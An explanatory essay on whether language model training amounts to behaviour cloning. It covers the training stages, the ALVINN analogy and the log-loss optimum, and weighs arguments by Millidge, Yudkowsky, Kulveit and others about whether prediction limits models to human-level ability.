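# Language Model Training as Behaviour Cloning, and the Limits This Implies

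## How language models are trained, and what behaviour cloning is

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to each thing that could come next. To write, it picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Chatbots and coding assistants work this way. Developers train the model to produce these probabilities, first on an enormous body of text, much of it written by people, and later on smaller sets of chosen answers.

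Behaviour cloning is an older idea from robotics. An engineer records someone doing a task, then fits a program to the recordings so that it does what the person did in each situation. It is the simplest form of imitation learning, which means learning a task from examples of someone performing it. Some researchers hold that most language model training is behaviour cloning. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write that the main training stages "predominantly rely on imitation learning". If they are right, what roboticists know about the limits of copying should also apply to language models, or at least to the training stages that rely on it.

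### The stages of training

Language models process and produce text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The vocabulary is the fixed list of all the tokens a model can use. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, 2026) documents six openly released models. The five larger models use a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, and the smallest uses one of 64,256, so it needs more tokens to represent the same text. At each position in a text, a model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

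In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers feed the model web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers. The model predicts each token from the tokens before it, and an optimisation procedure then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to give the token that actually came next a higher probability. The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, and four of the smaller ones on about 22 trillion. Developers often follow pretraining with midtraining, a shorter period of the same training on more carefully selected text. The result is a base model, which *Controllable AI* (2026), a paper on steering generative models, describes as "fluent and broadly knowledgeable" but not yet adapted to any particular task. Given a question, a base model may well answer it, but it may also continue with more questions, as an exam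 paper would.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. Developers collect prompts together with answers they would like the model to give, and continue next-token training on those. As written in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the objectives of the two stages differ only in that SFT takes the prompt as given and scores the model's predictions of the answer. According to *Controllable AI*, SFT mostly draws out and formats abilities that the base model already has. That seems about right for tone and layout, but less so where the answers contain long worked reasoning, as some do in the SFT data for the Allen Institute for AI's reasoning models, described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025).

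In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes answers, a person or program gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For qualities that only people can judge, annotators compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Developers then train a second model to predict these choices and use its scores as the reward. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Yang and colleagues trace the large-scale use of RL on language models to InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained this way in 2022.

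When a program can check the answer, by running tests on code or comparing a final number with the known solution, developers don't need a learned reward model. Researchers call this kind of reward a verifiable reward. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the Mellum 2 developers chose it because noise from a learned reward model could otherwise dominate the training signal. The method doesn't work for tasks such as writing a tactful condolence letter, because no program can check for tact.

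Ettinger and colleagues trained their models in the usual order, with up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of midtraining, and another 50 or 100 billion to get the models used to long documents. They then applied SFT, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and RL with verifiable rewards. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the stages through long-document training took about 47 days, and the later stages took about nine.

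This order is customary but not required. The same team also ran RL directly on the base model, without SFT first. According to *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team used RL to train five specialist copies of its largest model, merged them into one, and finished with SFT. In all these recipes, next-token training on existing text still uses most of the compute.

### ALVINN, the van that copied its driver

The textbook case of behaviour cloning is ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s to steer a converted Chevy van. The first version learned from computer-generated pictures of roads rather than from a human driver, though accounts of its history often blur this. Pomerleau (1989), in *ALVINN*, trained the network on 1,200 of these pictures, each paired with the correct steering, which the generator worked out. That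 network drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus. In the report, learning from a human driver was still only a plan.

Pomerleau carried out this plan in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. Software shrank each camera image to a 30 by 32 grid, and a small neural network took the 960 values as input. Each of its 30 output units stood for a steering direction between sharp left and sharp right. While a person drove, the system adjusted the network to bring its output for the current image closer to the person's current steering. After about five minutes of training at 4 miles per hour, the network could steer at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including on parts of the road it had never encountered.

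Training fitted the network to pairs of images and steering directions. Nobody specified what the edge of a road looks like or scored the network's driving.

Pomerleau also saw that, because a competent driver keeps to the middle of the road, the recordings never show how to get back there after drifting off. To fix this, he shifted each image sideways in software to make 14 extra images in which the van seemed to be off-centre, and corrected the steering for each. Researchers disagree about whether language models drift in a comparable way.

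### The correspondence, item by item

The theory of imitation learning has general terms for such cases. A *state* is the situation in which the learner must act, and an *action* is what it does there. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *demonstrator* is whoever produced the recordings. Technical papers call the demonstrator the "expert", but Foster, Block and Misra (2024) stress in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the expert's policy is arbitrary and need not be good. Behaviour cloning means training a policy by supervised learning to give high probability to the demonstrator's recorded actions. Each of these terms has a counterpart in language model training.

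| Term | ALVINN | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | The camera image | The text so far, including any prompt |
| Action | A steering direction | The next token |
| Policy | The network, from image to steering | The model, from text so far to a probability for each next token |
| Demonstrator | The person driving | The author of the text |
| One demonstration | One drive | One document |
| Effect of an action | The van moves and the view changes | The token joins the end of the text |
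| Training objective | Match the driver's steering | Log loss on the author's next token |
| Reward | None | None in pretraining or SFT; a score in RL |

Foster and colleagues write out the cloning objective for this case and find it equivalent to the standard pretraining objective. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, likewise treat next-token prediction as "a special case of behavior cloning". Researchers agree that the formulas match but disagree about how much this explains.

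### What the objective rewards

The objective is to make the following quantity, the log loss, as small as possible:

loss = − Σ log p(next token | text so far)

The sum runs over every token in the training text, and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) uses the phrase "The quick brown fox", where the next token is "jumps". An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives "jumps" a probability of 1/32,000, for a loss of 10.37 (with natural logarithms). The loss falls to 0.69 at a probability of one half and to zero at a probability of 1.

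The logarithm also makes the probability of a whole text easier to work with. That probability is the product of the text's next-token probabilities, which is an extremely small number, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum of numbers of ordinary size. Minimising the log loss therefore maximises the probability the model assigns to the recorded texts as a whole.

What would a perfect score look like? Take one particular stretch of text, and suppose that token x follows it a fraction q(x) of the time. The model gives x the probability p(x). Its average loss at that point is

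− Σ q(x) log p(x)

A model whose probabilities equal the true fractions would have the loss − Σ q(x) log q(x). The first model's excess over the second is

Σ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)]

This excess can never be negative. The proof needs only the fact that log u is at most u − 1 for any positive u, with equality only when u is 1. Put u = p(x)/q(x), multiply by q(x) and add up over the tokens that do occur:

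Σ q(x) log [p(x) / q(x)] ≤ Σ p(x) − Σ q(x) ≤ 0

The last step holds because the fractions q(x) add up to 1 and the probabilities p(x) add up to at most 1. Flipping the sign gives the excess, so the excess is at least zero, and it is zero only when p equals q everywhere. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. Even this minimum is above zero, because the text is partly unpredictable.

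For example, suppose that 70 of 100 authors complete the sentence "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" and 30 with "Sydney", and treat each city name as one token. If the model assigns probability P to "Canberra" and 1 − P to "Sydney", its average loss is − 0.7 log P − 0.3 log (1 − P).

| Probability given to "Canberra" | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 |
| 0.90 | 0.765 |
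| 0.99 | 1.389 |
| 1.00 | infinite |

The log loss is lowest at 0.7. A model that always gave the right answer would score worse than one that reproduced the authors' error rate, because the loss has no term for which group of authors was correct.

Other losses would give a different outcome. *Imitation Learning*, a set of course notes by Liu, gives the example of drivers in similar situations, some of whom turn left and others right, both safely. A policy that outputs a single steering angle and minimises squared error learns the average, which is to drive straight ahead. A language model assigns a separate probability to each token, so it can represent both options in the proportions found in its training data.

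Almost any passage of more than a few dozen tokens occurs only once in a corpus, so a model that fully minimised its loss on that corpus would have memorised it. The useful result concerns the process that generated the text, and so also covers text the model has never seen. To obtain it, Foster and colleagues assume that the demonstrator is *realizable*, meaning that the model can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly. Under this assumption, the cloned policy approaches the original as demonstrations accumulate. The gap between them, measured by the squared Hellinger distance (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are), shrinks in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations. Rohatgi and colleagues doubt that the assumption always holds for language, because a model of limited capacity may be unable to represent the distribution of all text on the internet.

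### Temperature and horizon

A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities a model learned in training before the software uses them to generate text. Yang and colleagues explain that the software divides the model's raw score for each token by the temperature, then converts the scores into probabilities. This is equivalent to raising every learned probability to the power of one over the temperature and rescaling the results so they add up to 1.

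At temperature 1 the learned probabilities are unchanged, and the model in the example answers "Canberra" 70% of the time. At 0.5 the share rises to 84%, and at 2 it falls to 60%. Near zero the model almost always picks the most likely token, so it almost never answers "Sydney". Strictly, then, a trained model reproduces the distribution of its data only at temperature 1. At a low temperature, picking the most likely token at nearly every step can produce a text that no author in the corpus would have written.

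The *horizon* is the number of successive actions in one episode. ALVINN could process 25 images a second, so a half-mile drive at full speed took roughly 2,250 steering decisions. For a language model, the horizon is the length of the output in tokens. As Yang and colleagues point out, this length depends on the policy, because the output ends when the model produces an end-of-text token or reaches a limit the developers have set.

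In pretraining and SFT, the model predicts each token from text the demonstrator wrote, but in use it predicts from text it has written itself. The horizon matters because it measures how long the model goes on predicting from its own text.

### Where the correspondence is looser than in robotics

When a language model picks a token, that token is always added to the end of its text, so the only randomness is in the model's own choices. Driving is much less predictable, because where a van ends up after steering left also depends on its speed, the camber of the road and the other traffic. Text becomes less predictable too once the model works as an agent. The RL environments in *K2-Horizon* include a search engine and simulated users, whose replies the model neither writes nor can fully foresee.

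ALVINN copied one driver at a time, with one aim, on one road. A pretraining corpus has millions of demonstrators, including novelists, advertisers, schoolchildren and forum commenters. The mathematics still applies, since it needs only the frequency of each next token given the text so far. But the "expert policy" is then a statistical blend that belongs to no single person, and it makes little sense to ask what the blend was trying to achieve. The text so far does narrow the range of likely authors. After three paragraphs of careful geography, the share who go on to write "Sydney" is presumably well below 30%.

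Some of the demonstrators that a language model clones are other models. Roughly 10 trillion of the pretraining tokens in *K2-Horizon* are synthetic, meaning other models generated them, and the team did not check most of this text for correctness.

Behaviour cloning fits even less well as a description when text records facts the author didn't choose, as much text does. The next digit in a tide table depends on the moon and the shape of the harbour, not on the person typing it. The same is true of football results, share prices and the output of laboratory instruments. Calling such a token the author's action is a stretch. The K2 Team instead treats each token as a *label* for the text before it, much as "cat" might label a photograph. The team keeps a document containing "2+2=5" because it sees the 5 as one wrong label among many right ones, whereas behaviour cloning treats the 5 as a demonstrator's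 action. Under either description, the loss is lowest when the model gives the 5 a probability equal to how often it follows the same text in the data.

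## The case that a language model is a copy of the behaviour in its data

Some researchers draw a strong conclusion from the match between the two formulas. They hold that a language model is a copy of the behaviour in its data, and that better training only makes the copy more faithful. At its strongest, the argument runs like this:

1. In pretraining and SFT, the log loss falls only when the model gives a higher probability to the tokens that came next in the text.
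2. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data.
3. Nothing in the loss depends on whether the text was true, useful or successful at what its author was attempting.
4. With more data and a larger network, training gets closer to the lowest possible loss.
5. More data and a larger network therefore bring a better copy of the behaviour in the data, not better behaviour.

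A model that copies its data can still improve a lot. If a small model writes garbled French, a larger one will write better French, because most of the French in the data isn't garbled. On this view, the improvement stops at the standard of the people who wrote the data. A larger model may get better at predicting which authors will mistakenly write "Sydney", but correcting them wouldn't lower its loss. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, criticises the whole method for lacking a measure of success.

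Practitioners make the same argument about SFT. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, writes that a model trained by imitation can match its demonstrator but never surpass it, and that more demonstrations don't raise this limit. Verma adds that nobody can demonstrate good judgement for every situation a model will meet. As an example, Verma describes fine-tuning a model on thousands of records of expert web searches, many of which included a second search after a poor first one. Given a real question, the model searched once, got mediocre results and answered anyway. This is weaker evidence for the limit than it seems, because the experts did search again when they needed to, and the model failed to imitate them.

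### Millidge's essay on the limits of prediction

The AI researcher Beren Millidge applied the argument to pretraining in an August 2025 essay. He was responding to a view once common among enthusiasts for larger models, that a perfect predictor can predict anything, so enough pretraining should lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. A model has to learn some arithmetic to complete "5 + 4 =", so perhaps it would have to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, to complete "The solution to alignment is:".

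Millidge replies that pretraining fits a model to the distribution of text on the web, which contains no superintelligent behaviour. Even if a model could somehow solve alignment, it would also have learned that the problem is unsolved and that people keep saying so. It would therefore be very unlikely to write the solution down, because the solution would be a wrong prediction of web text.

Clever prompting doesn't get around this, according to Millidge. A developer could present the prompt as a page from a textbook published in 2050, but on today's web, text that opens that way mostly comes from discussions of prompting and from eccentric forums. SFT changes what the model predicts from a web page to the replies of some unnamed person who answers questions. That person isn't omniscient either, and would probably reply that alignment is a difficult problem with no agreed solution.

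Millidge thinks that pretraining should be able to produce new knowledge by combining huge amounts of existing knowledge, and that models probably contain many discoveries already. Extracting one could take a prompt with nearly as much information as the answer. The outcome also depends on the data, since a model trained on many records of superintelligent behaviour would copy that behaviour instead.

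Millidge also suggests, more speculatively, that fitting the data more closely could make a model less capable. Children learning English often say "goed" for a while because they apply the past-tense rule too widely, and later learn "went". A model might similarly over-generalise partway through training and gain abilities beyond anything in its data, then lose them as it fits the data more closely.

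### Abilities that appear and then disappear

*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) reports small experiments in which in-context learning, the ability to work out a task from examples in the prompt, appeared and then faded when training continued much longer, even though the training loss kept falling. The network came to rely instead on associations it had stored during training. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) reproduces the effect, also at small scale, and traces it to competition between solutions inside the network. A solution that fits the training set better slowly displaces one that works well on unfamiliar data.

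*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows the switch with a puzzle about urns. Each training sequence is a series of balls drawn from one of a fixed set of urns, and the model has to predict the next ball. It can estimate the urn's contents from the balls drawn so far, which works for any urn, or it can identify which training urn the balls came from, which is more accurate for those urns but worse for new ones. With a moderate number of urns, the models began by estimating the contents and ended up identifying the training urn. Adding urns delayed the switch, and the delay grew faster than the number of urns. Web text is far more varied than any set of urns, so a large model may finish pretraining long before it would switch.

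Other lost abilities fit Millidge's suggestion less well. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) describes a model with 11.5 million parameters that learned to continue "Sue cried because" with "she", although "he" is more common in the corpus as a whole. It scored 0.94 on such sentences after 925 training steps and almost zero by step 4,400. The training text still contained the evidence for the rule, so the model became a worse copy of its data when it lost the rule.

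In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026), models trained in the usual way got better at handling texts longer than their training texts until 12,000 to 28,000 steps, and then got worse. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, greatly reduced the problem. This suggests that the decline was ordinary overfitting, which developers can often prevent.

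The evidence from a large model is more erratic. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model scored 81% on one test of generalisation after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Since the ability returned within 40 billion tokens, a better fit to the data had not permanently replaced it. None of these experiments involved an ability beyond human level, so Millidge's suggestion remains a possibility, though experiments in toy settings have demonstrated a mechanism for it.

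### Objective, optimum and trained network

The claim that a language model copies the behaviour in its data can be about the training objective, the model that would perfectly optimise that objective, or the network that training actually produces. People often argue for one of these claims and conclude another.

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| **Objective:** the loss measures only how well the model predicts the data | Nothing beyond the formula |
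| **Optimum:** a model with the lowest possible loss writes text with the same frequencies as the data | Sampling at temperature 1, and prompts that the data covers |
| **Trained network:** the models that developers produce behave as the data does | Training that reaches the optimum, sampling at temperature 1, and no useful generalisation outside the data |

The claim about the objective is correct for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, but it implies little on its own. Training on a loss with no term for truth can still produce a model that encodes many facts, because they help it predict text. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, goes further and argues that predicting people can take more ability than they have.

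The claim about the optimum depends on how developers sample from the model. At a temperature near zero, the model in the "Canberra" example makes fewer mistakes than the people who wrote its training text. The claim also depends on the prompt, because the loss does not constrain the model's predictions after text that never occurs in the data.

A perfect score on the training data doesn't determine what a model does elsewhere. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this in *Position* with an artificial language whose only valid strings are some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "aabb". The prompt "abaa" is already invalid, but a model could still make the numbers of a's and b's equal by adding "bb". No such prompt appears in the data, so the loss is the same whether or not the model does this. A network trained only on valid strings made the numbers equal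 for 43.7% of invalid prompts. Reizinger and colleagues trained two more networks with extra examples, helpful for one and misleading for the other. All three reached the same minimal loss but differed widely in how often they made the numbers equal. The claim that a model can do nothing useful outside its data therefore needs a separate argument.

Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, measured how close real networks come to the optimum. The study used Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and public training data. For roughly 84,000 strings from the data, Izzo compared the models' next-token probabilities with the true frequencies, using total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For a fifth of the strings, the distance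 was at most 0.0056, which is almost a perfect match. Most of the best matches were templates and stock pieces of code that recur many times with the same continuation. Agreement generally improved with model size and further training.

Many of the worst matches were strings that occur only once or twice in the corpus. The words "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" occur once, so a model that copied the corpus perfectly would always continue them with the same token. The largest Pythia model instead spread its probability over many continuations. This increases the training loss, but it is desirable in a model of English.

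Izzo found that, for strings that occur at least 10,000 times in the data, the largest model matched the continuations less closely when they were more varied. The rank correlation between variety and mismatch was 0.81. The mismatch was smaller for longer inputs. A real model may therefore not reproduce the 70–30 split between "Canberra" and "Sydney" precisely, even with plenty of examples.

Chance explains only part of the gap between the models and their data. Izzo compared separate training runs of the same model and found that the larger networks were closer to each other than to the data, so they depart from it in a systematic way. These were Pythia models, which are small by current standards, and bigger models may match their data more closely. Still, anyone who argues for a ceiling has to show that such departures never help.

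### A copy of whom?

A corpus has millions of authors, so a limit set by "the demonstrator" could mean the average author, the best one or something else. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe a base model as a mixture of speakers. In simplified form:

p(reply | text so far) = Σ p(speaker | text so far) × p(reply | speaker, text so far)

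The sum runs over possible speakers and their moods, beliefs and goals. The data doesn't label any of these, so the model has to infer them from the text. A prompt changes the result by making some speakers more likely than others.

In an imaginary mathematics forum, 10% of the authors are experts who answer correctly 90% of the time, and the rest are right 30% of the time. A model that copied the forum perfectly would be right 36% of the time if the prompt gave no information about the author. If the prompt reads like an expert's work and raises the probability of an expert to 80%, accuracy rises to 78%. If the author is certain to be an expert, accuracy reaches 90%, and no prompt can raise it further at temperature 1, because an average can't exceed its largest member. The limit therefore depends on which behaviours a prompt can select, and only a little on the average author's level. Millidge's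 textbook from 2050 fails because the data has no such author to select.

To test how closely base models match people, Kang and colleagues had base models and fine-tuned versions of them write the next human message in real conversations. They scored how similar the generated messages were, as a collection, to the human ones, with 1 meaning statistically indistinguishable. On Reddit threads and two sets of chatbot logs, the larger base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97, and the fine-tuned versions scored well below that. Because the scores compare whole collections, high scores are compatible with the mismatches that Izzo found for particular strings.

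The match is also poorer for speakers who know little. A faithful copy of a less educated person would make as many errors as that person, but Kang and colleagues report that models playing such people struggle to "unknow" facts and usually make fewer errors than real people do.

Fine-tuning can make one kind of speaker the default. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. Even before that training, a prompt with fourteen sample conversations can get a base model to reply like a helpful assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a related hypothesis, that later training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers, so its values come from what those fragments contain. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete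 their account is. Anthropic's shorter version, *persona selection model*, suggests that longer and more intensive later training might make models less like any character from the data.

If the position is right, it predicts four limits:

- **No better than the demonstrators:** a model will not outperform the best behaviour in its data that a prompt can select.
- **Growing errors:** a small mistake will take the model into situations its data doesn't cover, where it will make more mistakes, a problem that *Physical AI* (2026) describes in robots.
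- **Unfounded confidence:** a model will copy the assured tone of people who knew what they were talking about, whether or not it has their knowledge.
- **Missing reasoning:** a model will struggle where authors wrote down their answers but rarely their working, as happens in the theoretical analysis in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025).

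## The case that predicting people is harder than being one of them

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting what someone will write often takes more ability than writing it. The view that a model can't outdo its demonstrators assumes that it never does. He uses "GPT", the name of OpenAI's family of language models, for any model trained to predict the next token. Most of his post is examples of text that is easy to write but hard to predict.

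### Hashes and prime factors

A hash function turns any text, the plaintext, into a string of characters called the hash. The widely used SHA-256 turns "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba. A computer does this almost instantly. Cryptographers designed the function to make recovering an unknown plaintext from its hash much harder, and no known method is much better than trying one candidate after another.

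Suppose that a web page lists pairs, with the hash first and the plaintext second, and that each plaintext is eight random lowercase letters. The page's author picks the letters, runs the function once and writes the two results in reverse order. A language model gets the hash first and has to predict the letters. If it can't break the hash, the best it can do is give each letter a probability of 1/26. With each letter counted as one token, its loss on the plaintext is

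8 × log 26 ≈ 26.1

A model that could recover the plaintext would have a loss of zero. There are about 209 billion possible plaintexts, so finding the right one by trying them in turn would take about 104 billion runs of the function on average, whereas the author ran it once. With 20 letters instead of eight, a machine that tried a trillion candidates a second would need about 300 million years.

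The task is hard because the plaintext comes second. If it came first, the model would only have to compute the function, as the author did. Yudkowsky gives a similar example of a list in which each line has the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. An author who has chosen 43 and 47 only has to multiply them to write 2,021, but the model has to factor 2,021 to predict what comes next. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to factor their product on an ordinary computer, and Yudkowsky doesn't expect GPT to do it either.

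### Experiments, drafts and mistakes

Ordinary text can be hard to predict for the same reason. In a paper's results section, scientists report what their experiment produced. To predict those results, a model would have to know enough about the subject to make the experiment unnecessary. Cleo Nardo's *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* gives the example of chess games that people post online, played between copies of Stockfish, a program far stronger than any person. A model that predicted the moves well would have to play at Stockfish's level. Nardo suggests thinking of the internet as written by the whole universe, with people as the part that does the typing.

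Authors also have more time than the model. A person might spend an hour on the verses for a rap battle, or days revising an essay, whereas a model predicts each token in a single pass through its network. Its loss is lower if it can predict, in one pass per token, each token of text that took the author several drafts.

Yudkowsky also distinguishes predicting an error from making one. An actress who knew a man well enough could play him convincingly, including his mistakes, without being as error-prone as he is. Likewise, a model that gives "Sydney" a probability of 30% after "The capital of Australia is" may have learned that Canberra is the capital and that 30% of authors get this wrong.

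### What the loss rewards and what training delivers

These examples support the fairly narrow conclusion that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement past the human level as long as the data contains tokens that a more able predictor could predict better than people can. A model with human-level ability could still lower its loss by predicting those tokens better. That is enough to refute the argument that models must stop at human level because people wrote the text.

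Training won't necessarily produce such abilities. If eight-letter hash pairs like those above appeared once in every billion tokens, breaking the hash would lower the average loss by only 0.000000026 per token. A network of limited size can lower its loss more by using its capacity for other patterns. Training also works through small adjustments, and partial progress towards breaking a hash barely lowers the loss. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, which doesn't reveal that the plaintext differs from "hello" by only one capital letter.

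Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a related point in reply to Yudkowsky. He imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which the player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Playing perfectly requires breaking the encryption, which makes the game in one sense harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a program that wins a third of its games is not impressive. We therefore learn little about a system that is far from perfect by knowing how hard its task is to do perfectly.

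A blog post from mid-2026, *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, gives a more realistic example, which it credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors write case histories of patients with a new disease they don't understand. They can record that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later developed a fever without having a theory of the disease, but a model may need one to predict the fever reliably. Training can make progress on this kind of problem because a model that has learned only that coughs and fevers go together already does better than chance, and each further regularity it learns lowers its loss a little more.

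The post also reports that an old Llama model said each half of a cube cut in two has three faces, and that modern models answer correctly. This improvement is weak evidence about what training on prediction can achieve, because developers now also train models in other ways. The post concludes only that there is no clear ceiling on how capable these models could become.

A model's output also may not display every ability the model has. A model that could break hashes would show this ability when given a hash, because the right plaintext is the most likely continuation. But a model that understood the new disease better than the doctors did would still predict more of the same mistake when asked to continue a doctor's mistaken explanation. This is why Millidge, in *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025), can expect that even a model that had solved alignment would not write the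 solution down.

In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, titotal imagined a future GPT trained only on chess games between people. It would use its ability to model Magnus Carlsen's play, and would lose badly to Stockfish. Tom Shlomi replied that texts often give an outcome before the events that led to it. Shlomi thought that if each game record named the winner before the moves, a user could get superhuman play by asking for a game that White wins.

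A simple calculation supports part of this. Suppose players choose a strong move in half their games, and win 80% of those games and 40% of the others. The strong move then appears in two-thirds of the games they won, so a model asked for a win would choose it more often than the players did. The model would do better than the average player, but this doesn't show that it would beat the best one.

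In another online discussion, *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, dxu asked whether a model would reach human-level intelligence internally before its writing matched that of people. habryka expected it to develop "many vastly superhuman capabilities", such as memorising more facts than anyone alive and predicting the next token better. Researchers had already tested whether models predict the next token better than people do.

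### People against models at next-token prediction

In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) built a website where people did the same task as a language model. They guessed the most likely next token in a passage of web text, saw the correct one, and moved on to the next. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses.

The human players were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3, then one of the largest models, was right 56% of the time on the same dataset. Even GPT-Neo-125M, a model with about a thousandth as many parameters, beat every player. Practice made little difference. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

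Counting correct guesses ignores the rest of a model's probabilities, so Shlegeris and colleagues also tried to estimate people's log loss. Because nobody can write down a probability for each of 50,000 tokens, the team showed 54 participants a passage and two possible next tokens, the real one and one generated by GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. Participants chose one of 11 probabilities, from 1% to 99%, that a given token was the real one. From these answers, the team estimated that people's loss was higher than GPT-2 small's.

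The second result is less secure than the first. Some players found the scoring hard to understand, and people are poor at giving probabilities that match how often they are right. The first experiment had a problem too, since the players weren't used to seeing text cut into tokens. When the team counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap narrowed considerably.

Shlegeris and colleagues reject an earlier estimate that put people ahead of GPT-3, because it came from fitting a curve to ratings of text from much weaker models and extending it far beyond the data. They also cite an experiment on a podcast transcript, in which the combined guesses of 50 people were right 28% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-2.

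GPT-2 predicted text better than people do, even though it wrote far less coherently. Writing coherently requires only one reasonable continuation, while predicting well requires spreading probability well over all the plausible ones. A predictor also benefits from knowing countless names, stock phrases and formatting habits. The experiments therefore support Yudkowsky's claim that predicting text and writing it are different tasks, but they are much weaker evidence that good predictors reason well. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that models may have predicted better because they store more general knowledge than people, and that they could still be poor at planning.

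### Is the task harder than being a person?

Yudkowsky ends his post with a stronger claim, calling it "naked mathematical truth" that GPT's training task is harder than being an actual human. Because the task is also different from being human, he would be surprised if GPTs ended up thinking the way people do.

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, agreed in the comments that the task has no ceiling at human level but called this comparison wrong. He argued that brains also predict their next sensory inputs, and that this task has no upper limit either. He mentioned a friend who worked on the data analysis behind the Higgs boson discovery, which required predicting the combined results of huge numbers of particle collisions. On his account, people and GPTs differ in the data they predict, the structure of the brain or network, and the limits on its computation. These differences could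 lead a model to think like a person or very unlike one.

Kulveit also doubts that a model would work like the actress. He divides a person's errors into systematic and random ones. The simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to run the same faulty process that produced it, in which case the model is copying the error after all. Predicting exactly which random error someone will make is more like predicting lottery numbers, and a model with limited resources would gain little by trying.

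Scott Alexander develops the comparison with brains in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. A child may learn addition partly by predicting the teacher's next word after "three plus three is", but an adult adding numbers is just doing arithmetic. Alexander also cites Anthropic's research on how its model Claude predicts line breaks in text. The network represents the position in the line as a point on a helix in a six-dimensional space, which nobody would have guessed from the training objective. This weakens both Yudkowsky's inference from an inhuman task to inhuman thinking and the inference from the cloning formula that a model merely copies.

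Yudkowsky replied to Kulveit that he meant being human is not enough to do GPT's task, and wasn't ranking the two tasks at their theoretical limits. He concluded that imitating human text can produce something smarter than the text. Kulveit accepted that conclusion but still thought the post's argument for it was faulty.

A later review of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* accuses the post of claiming more than it defends. The post shows that GPT's *training task* is prediction, but its title is a claim about what GPTs themselves *are*, which depends on what training produces. The reviewer prefers Nardo's essay, which explicitly does not claim that a model would actually learn superhuman chess. The criticism seems fair, although Yudkowsky needs only the claim about the training task to answer the argument he was attacking. The reviewer adds that the whole question had stopped mattering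 in practice by 2024, because developers were no longer training models only to predict human text.

### Simulators, and where the ability comes from

In his post, Yudkowsky also rejects the word "simulator", which the pseudonymous writer janus proposed for language models in 2022. On janus's account, the trained network is like the laws of physics, and the characters in its text are like the things those laws govern. The laws of physics don't want anything, although they govern animals that do. In the same way, a network can generate a scheming villain and an honest detective in one story without being either.

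janus accepts that a language model is a behaviour clone but thinks the term misleading, because it suggests a copy of one demonstrator with that demonstrator's limits. A model that has learned the patterns behind many texts can continue a situation that appears in none of them. Predictor and simulator are largely compatible descriptions: the network gives probabilities for the next token, and repeatedly sampling from them runs the simulation.

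Kang and colleagues use a mixture formula with one factor for who is speaking and another for what that speaker would say. Yudkowsky thinks that working out exactly who is speaking is the harder part, and he doubts that a network predicts text by first learning to imitate anyone and then choosing whom to imitate. He compares predicting people to predicting how a flint handaxe will chip, which doesn't require behaving like flint. Christiano agrees that GPT probably doesn't work by first identifying a person and then simulating them.

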